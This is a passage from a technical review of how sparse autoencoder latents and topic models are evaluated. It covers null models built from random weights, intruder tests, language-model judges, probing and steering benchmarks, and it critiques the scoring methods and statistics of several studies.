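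- Two versions have random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of them keeps the trained token embeddings.
- Another version has the weights that Pythia started with before any training.
- As a control, the trained model gets a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that "papers" never looks the same twice.

For each version, they trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on 100 million tokens. They then sampled 100 latents per SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain each latent and score the explanations by fuzzing.

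In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. Interpretability scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active latents per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their explanations scored about as well.

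A network with random weights still turns each token into a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for "papers" or "Stark". When Heap and colleagues removed that consistency in a control, the scores collapsed. So a good part of the score may reflect that the same word always starts as the same vector, which requires no training.

To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, they calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens,

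$$H = -\sum_{t} \pi_t \ln \pi_t$$

where $\pi_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top passages. A latent that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on 20 tokens has an entropy of about 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents are more abstract. In the random models it stayed low.

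Easy latents did score best in the random versions of the largest model, where scores fell as entropy rose. This relationship was weaker in the trained version, which had some latents with both high entropy and high scores. Researchers hope to find latents like these, but an average over 100 latents hides them. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticising the averages and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

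The explanations were often poor even for simple latents. In one random model, one latent activated on the word "small" in all of its top passages. Its explanation was "Adjectives describing size, or nouns representing concepts or objects", followed by a qualification.

### SAEs that can hardly learn

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They trained four versions of each of several kinds of SAE, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. The first version was trained normally. In the second, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in the third they froze the encoder instead. In the fourth, each decoder direction could move only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction.

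The table shows results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents per token. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent predicts a label, such as a text's language or sentiment, and 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.

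| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average detection score was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed close to its random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match normal ones, and that good scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

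"Match" is too strong a word, particularly for interpretability. The detection score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In two of the three restricted versions, the encoder is trained without restriction, so they are weak null models for this score. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the detection score does respond to what the encoder has learned. Still, 30% is a notable share of random activation patterns to have a passable explanation.

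A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start isn't very random. It can be the sum of 0.8 times the starting direction and 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to the start, so it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which still allows a learned part of 0.31, the editing score was 0.68 and probing accuracy was 0.64. These modest losses support the main criticism of those two measures better than the results at 0.8 do.

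They repeated the tests with three random starts, on another layer and on Llama 3 8B. The normal SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The detection scores come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE.

One possible defence of SAEs is that groups of latents may be meaningful even if single latents aren't. Korznikov and colleagues reply that probes using five latents did only 3.0% to 7.9% better on normal SAEs than on the best restricted ones. However, these percentages are relative to total accuracy, not accuracy above chance. In the table's setting, five latents gave 0.85 for the normal SAE and 0.80 for the best restricted one, or 35 and 30 points above chance.

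Their test on artificial data is more relevant to common words. They made 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, each active with a probability between about 1 in 16 and 1 in 300,000. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the data without learning most of the features. The 9% figure is not an estimate for language models, because the artificial problem is harder, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with 160 active latents in 2,304.

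### Latents that recur across training runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the highest-scoring latents are not always the least meaningful, so a high score is not necessarily a bad sign. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. A latent counted as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call latents stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable.

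Stable latents had higher detection scores, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among them. They were also less often tied to surface patterns. Among latents that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy.

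This result need not conflict with Heap and colleagues' results, because the two involve different kinds of surface pattern. The best-scoring latents in the random networks were tied to a few tokens, often a single word. The unstable latents in GPT-2 tend to respond to fragments, such as "wr" at the start of a word, or to odd mixtures, such as words that start with "Rum", "mist" and "of". Such mixtures are hard to explain and hard to spot. The stable group also has single-word latents, including one for "firm" and one for variations of "dig". So a latent can be tied to a word, score well and still recur in almost every run.

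Frequency may also account for some of the difference in scores. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. When Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group contributes to reconstruction, they adjusted for this by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. They don't describe a similar adjustment for the detection scores. Rare latents are often only just strong enough to be active. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts, the activations closest to the TopK cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. No explanation could predict activity that depends on such small changes in wording, so latents near the cutoff would score badly even if they had a clear meaning.

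The detection test has an unclear baseline. According to the paper, the judge sees 14 passages per latent, two chosen at random and the rest from places where the latent is active. A judge who always answered yes would then be right about 86% of the time, but the average score for a standard SAE was only 82%. Two of the paper's numbers may be swapped, in which case always answering no would give 71%, but 50% is the wrong figure for chance under either reading.

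Recurrence across runs reveals the failure that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, detection scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 latents can't give each token its own latent, and every run divides the tokens differently.

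But recurrence isn't a complete measure of quality. SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, yet they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. Different runs find nearly the same subspace for the unstable latents and divide it differently, as they do with dense latents, so unstable latents aren't simply noise. Recurrence can also favour common words. A latent for "the" would probably recur in every run, because frequent features influence training so strongly.

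### Null models and frequency checks

Topic scores and latent scores both need a null model and a comparison between items of similar frequency. For a topic, random lists of words that appear in as many documents as the topic's top words can provide both. If each word is in 90% of documents, a random list scores about −0.11 per pair on Mimno and colleagues' measure, so a topic of such words has to score above that to count as coherent.

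The right null model for latents depends on the question. An SAE trained on a random network shows how high a score can get without anything the language model has learned, while one with a random encoder shows how high it can get without learning when latents should activate. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their restricted versions alongside any new SAE, on the same data and from several random starts, and comparing the new SAE with them on each measure separately.

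The frequency check would compare latents with similar activation density and token entropy, so that a dictionary can't get a better average just by having more latents for single words. Giving the judge a plain list of the tokens that most activate a latent would also help. If the judge predicts as well from the list as from the written explanation, the explanation adds nothing to the list.

The inactive passages should also be harder, with subjects or words close to those that activate the latent. If all 50 inactive passages in the baseball example were about other sports, the explanation "sports" would score 50% instead of 97.5%.

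## Intruder tests and tests of usefulness

Coherence scores are meant to predict whether people would find a topic coherent. It is more direct to ask people, preferably through a task with a right answer, such as an intruder test, in which a person tries to pick out the one item that doesn't belong with the others. Intruder tests are better evidence than automatic scores, but a topic made up of stopwords can easily pass, and so can a latent for "the". They also don't measure whether a latent helps anyone detect or change what a language model does, which requires separate tests.

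### Planted words and planted topics

Researchers used to judge topic models mostly by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents it was not fitted to. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) compared this measure with human judgement in two tasks.

In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another. Most people quickly spot the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and the score will be about one in six.

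Topic intrusion tests how well the topics fit a document. A person reads the document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the document's largest topics according to the model, and the intruder is a topic with a low share. The score for each answer is

$$\ln \theta_{\text{intruder}} - \ln \theta_{\text{chosen}}$$

where $\theta$ is a topic's share of the document. A correct answer scores 0. If the intruder's share is 0.1% and the person picks a topic with a share of 20%, the score is −5.3, so the model loses most when people reject a topic it considers important.

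Chang and colleagues tested LDA, pLSI (an older model that has no prior on topic mixtures), and the correlated topic model (which allows for topics that tend to occur together). Eight workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site did each task. The table shows the average log-probability per word on unseen documents, and values closer to zero are better.

| Corpus | Topics | LDA | Correlated topic model | pLSI |
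|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,447 *New York Times* articles | 50 | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| | 100 | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| | 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
| 10,000 Wikipedia articles | 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| | 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| | 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

The correlated topic model had the best log-probability in three of the six rows and did even better on a second measure of prediction. But people did worst on both tasks when given its topics, while LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases. Chang and colleagues suggest that correlated topics may make the task harder because the intruder can come from a closely related topic.

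They also found that people tended to find fewer intruders as held-out likelihood rose. But each of their trend lines has only three points, one for each number of topics, and every model predicted better with more topics. So the lines may only show that people find intruders harder to spot in narrow topics. The gaps in likelihood between models are also small, at most 0.04 nats between LDA and the correlated model, or 4% per word. The results are good evidence that held-out likelihood is a poor guide to readable topics, but they only weakly support the claim that improving it makes topics worse.

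### Stopwords in intruder tests

Chang and colleagues removed stopwords before fitting their models, so they did not test whether people would notice a topic full of them. The design of the word intrusion test suggests that it would miss the worst cases. If a topic's top words are "the, of, a, to, and" and the intruder is "museum", anyone can find the intruder, and the topic gets a perfect score. The test should work better on a topic that mixes stopwords with content words. For example, the forum topic about difficulties at school began "social, diagnosis, as, an, or", and few people could pick out a word added from another topic.

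Choosing an intruder of similar frequency would fix this. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, which tested six topic models on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Their judges, five philosophy students, therefore couldn't use frequency as a clue. But for a topic of "the, of, a, to", a matched intruder would have to be another stopword, and people could only guess. Prouteau and colleagues kept only content words for the models that work from word counts, so they did not try this case either. Their word intrusion results did not always agree with automatic coherence.

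They also introduced a task in which people see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. This task should expose how ordinary LDA scatters stopwords, because if "the" and "of" are at the top of every topic, a mixture of two topics looks just like a single topic.

Topic intrusion could detect a topic made entirely of stopwords. That topic would make up a large share of every document, so it would always be among the three genuine topics, and readers would probably pick "the, of, a, to" as the one that doesn't belong. If its share were 30% and the real intruder's 0.1%, each such answer would score −5.7. But this would also penalise Wallach and colleagues' asymmetric prior, which improves the other topics by collecting stopwords in one place, so a fair test would leave the stopword topic out.

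### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use language models in place of paid workers. Girrbach and Akata had Microsoft's Phi-4 look for a planted word among five words sampled from a topic's top 20. With 50 topics, it found the intruder 54% of the time for their SAE-based topic model and 45% for the next best model. With 500 topics, the rate for the SAE-based model fell to 40%.

These percentages are far below those in studies with people, partly because the task is harder. In a 2021 study of coherence scores by Hoyle and colleagues, people identified 70% to 80% of intruders, about the same as for LDA in the original experiment. A neural model called D-VAE did better than LDA on word intrusion, but LDA did better when people rated how well the words in the same topics belonged together. Specialised vocabulary may be one reason for the difference. Someone who has never heard of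 "basidia" or "hyphae" can still see that "album" doesn't belong with them, but may not rate the list highly.

In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) designed a test closer to how people use topics. A judge reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and names the category they suggest. The judge then rates from 1 to 5 how well each of seven other documents fits that category, and ranks them. A topic does well if the judge's ratings match how much of each document the model assigns to the topic. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human judge on these tasks. LDA did at least as well as two newer topic models.

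That is less reassuring when people disagree with each other. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's ratings scored 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia articles but only 0.31 to 0.37 for summaries of US bills. A language model can therefore match a typical person on the bills and still be an unreliable judge. Averages over many comparisons should be more reliable. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare topic models and found that its overall rankings agreed strongly with people's on two collections.

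### Intruders among latents

Reconstruction error at a given sparsity plays roughly the same role for SAEs as held-out likelihood does for topic models. Both are easy to compute on new text, but neither measures whether people can understand the features or topics.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to latents. Detection and fuzzing scores depend on the quality of a written explanation as well as on the latent, and this test needs no explanation. For each trial:

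1. Divide the latent's activations into ten groups by strength, and pick a group at random.
2. Take four passages of 32 tokens from that group, and highlight the tokens that activate the latent.
3. Add a passage that activates other latents but not this one, and highlight a similar number of its tokens at random.
4. Ask the judge which of the five is the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and took the test themselves on 56 latents. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the group with the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven.

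Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. That is high given how noisy the human scores were. A person saw only 10 to 20 trials per latent, and with 15 trials, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The human scores were usually higher than Claude's, so Claude was probably not finding patterns that people can't see. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time.

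Fuzzing agreed fairly well with the intruder test. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores and 0.74 with Claude's. Detection's correlations were lower, at 0.50 and 0.59, which makes sense because detection doesn't highlight tokens, as the intruder test and fuzzing do.

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a latent means the same thing at different activation strengths. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activate the latent and asked it to find the odd one out. When four passages were from the strongest group and one from the weakest, it succeeded 51% of the time. When four were from the weakest group and one from the strongest, it succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. Perhaps the strong passage showed the pattern so clearly that Llama took it for a typical example. Whatever the reason, people who interpret a latent from the passages that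 activate it most strongly may be wrong about what its weak activations mean.

### Why a latent for "the" passes

A latent for "the" should get a nearly perfect score on this test. The highlighted word is "the" in four passages and something else in the fifth, so a judge could find the intruder from the highlighted tokens alone. If the latent is active on every "the", the intruder can't contain the word at all.

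*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) measured how much a judge relies on this shortcut, though in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids. Each position in the chain is called a residue and serves as a token. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the intruder in 5,640 trials covering 141 latents.

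It was right 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that compared only the kinds of amino acid highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. Claude found the intruder in at least half the trials for 17 latents, and the rule did so for 16 of those 17. In 150 trials, the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the genuine passages. Claude's accuracy in these trials fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% in other trials with the same latents. (Its instructions told it to start from the kind of amino acid, which probably made it rely on this more.)

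Highlighting can also give the intruder away. The genuine passages were centred on the latent's strongest activation, so if Jedryszek and Crook had highlighted random positions in the intruder, a rule that picks the passage with no highlight at its centre would have scored 80%. They instead copied the pattern of highlights from another genuine passage, and a rule based only on positions then scored 20.4%. Accuracy also depended on how much the judge, Claude, could write. On latents for a single amino acid, which should be easy, it was 17% with a limit of 16 tokens and 97% with a limit of 512.

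For text, the remedy is again a matched intruder. If a latent supposedly responds to "bank" in the financial sense, the intruder should be a passage about rivers with "bank" highlighted. A judge who still finds the intruder must be using the context. For a latent that is active on every "the", no matched intruder exists, which shows that the latent is tied to the word. The latent could still be interpretable, but it would no longer count as evidence that the SAE has found something subtle.

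Selecting latents that recur across training runs doesn't solve the problem. Of the 17 latents that passed the protein test, five respond to functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. A filter for recurrence kept only one of the five. A simpler filter, which kept latents that mostly respond to one kind of amino acid, retained four and needed one SAE instead of three. The sample is tiny, and Jedryszek and Crook thought of the simpler filter after seeing the results, but recurrence again seems to favour simple latents.

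### Probing with and without latents

A latent can be easy to understand but not useful. One test of usefulness is whether latents help detect something, such as a harmful request. The obvious method to compare them with is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who also developed the frequency penalty, reported that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' messages better than probes limited to SAE latents. Linear probes also did better on kinds of message that were absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Girrbach and Akata count worse performance than linear probes and failures in steering among the main criticisms of SAEs.

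This comparison requires labelled examples, which favours the linear probe. Someone who has labels can find the best direction for the task directly, while the SAE's directions were learned beforehand to reconstruct ordinary text. An SAE might still help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives examples from many classification tasks, each using the single latent that best predicts the label. For telling whether a historical figure is male, the best latent responds to references to women, which is a sensible clue that the answer is no. But some of the other latents had wrong explanations, and some seemed unrelated to their task.

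Those unrelated latents could be useful if they reveal a flaw in the data. The paper acknowledges that ordinary classifiers might lead to the same discoveries. It argues that SAEs are more practical because explanations of many latents are already available on sites like Neuronpedia, and that SAEs can split a classifier's decision into separate clues.

### Steering on AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether researchers can make a language model bring a given concept into its answers. A judge, GPT-4o, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

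$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. In one example, researchers steered a model with a latent for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. It described Beijing, so it got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, and 0 overall. With a latent for alcohol, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

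In AxBench, simple methods steered models better than SAEs did, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

Common words would cause trouble here as well. If the concept is "the word *the*", unsteered answers already contain it many times, so the judge could give full marks for the concept without any steering, and the weakest steering would probably score best. Subtracting the concept rating of unsteered answers would expose such latents. These predictions follow from how the score works, but nobody seems to have tested them.

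In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and about 50 to 820 active latents per token. They measured interpretability with a detection score, and used AxBench's ratings to measure steering with 100 latents from each SAE.

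Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For interpretability and steering, tau was 0.298, so if there are no ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at about 50 active latents. At about 520 active latents, tau was −0.22, which could easily be chance with only 15 SAEs.

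Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They measured how much amplifying a latent changes

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j ,$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most probable next tokens, and kept the latents with the largest changes in either direction. (They say that lower values mean more confidence, but it is often the other way round. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.7. The error doesn't affect the selection, which ignores the sign.) The table shows average steering scores, out of a maximum of 2.

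| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by an earlier measure of effect on the output | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in next-token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing the right latents matters a lot. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5% over the earlier measure. The averages in the table imply a gain of only about 30%, so the 52.5% is presumably the average of the gains for individual SAEs.

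They also conclude that interpretability and usefulness are unrelated among the best steering latents, because tau fell to −0.07. But they calculated this tau using the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. SAEs that start with good scores have less room for large percentage gains, so a tau near zero is compatible with more interpretable SAEs still steering better after selection.

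### A partial defence of SAE steering

Poor labels may explain some of the bad results. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's explanations, which a language model wrote. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled latents with the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, from cooking to physics. They used each latent to predict a tag whenever it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. After dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag.

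With these labels, SAEs for Gemma 2 9B steered much better than AxBench had reported. On several forums they did about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. But they were worse than prompting, so the subtitle's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" doesn't hold for the simplest baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair rival because the model was trained to follow instructions. That is a fair point if the aim is to understand the model, but it won't matter to someone who only wants the model to talk about a particular topic, such as baseball.

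The LoRA and SAE scores also aren't quite comparable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, whereas the SAEs were tested on concepts for which a good latent had already been found. Many of these were simple and popular, and prompting also worked better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that requiring at least 50 posts may have helped by removing rare subjects, which an SAE is less likely to have learned. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

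Still, the labels seem to matter. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the latents usually had the effect their labels described. The results hardly changed when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering latents by their effect on the output. A latent that detects a subject well therefore often steers towards it too, which counts against Girrbach and Akata's suggestion that latents are themes rather than means of control.

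Both steering studies depend on a language model's ratings. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) checked a judge that used the same three criteria against human ratings of 1,200 texts. Agreement was adequate for the concept and for fluency but weaker for following the instruction. In 176 cases, the judge rated the connection with the instruction as strong where people rated it as weak, so scores for this criterion are probably too high. The judge can also be too strict. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, an answer steered with a latent for cavalry got 0 for the concept even though it mentions a hungry horse.

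### Choosing a test

Someone exploring documents with topics or latents needs to know whether those topics or latents sort the documents sensibly. Topic intrusion and *ProxAnn* measure this because both test whether a topic fits particular documents. Retrieval tests are also suitable, and word intrusion is a useful first check if the intruder is as common as the topic's own words. Steering scores don't matter here, since a latent can identify articles about hospitals without affecting what a model writes.

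To explain how a network works, researchers need to know both what activates a latent and what the network does with it. An intruder test with matched tokens helps answer the first question, but only an intervention can answer the second. The two methods can give opposite results. A dense latent often fails an intruder test because the passages that activate it look like any other text, yet Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents control the model's confidence.

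The only convincing test of an SAE for steering is to steer with it, using concepts chosen before anyone looks for latents, and to compare the results with prompting and with unsteered answers. Interpretability scores can narrow down which SAEs to try, especially sparse ones, but they are too weakly related to steering to replace this test. Someone who can change the prompt has little reason to steer with an SAE. The case for using one is stronger when the aim is to check an explanation, because if amplifying a latent makes a model write about China, that is better evidence for the latent's label than any number of passages that mention China.
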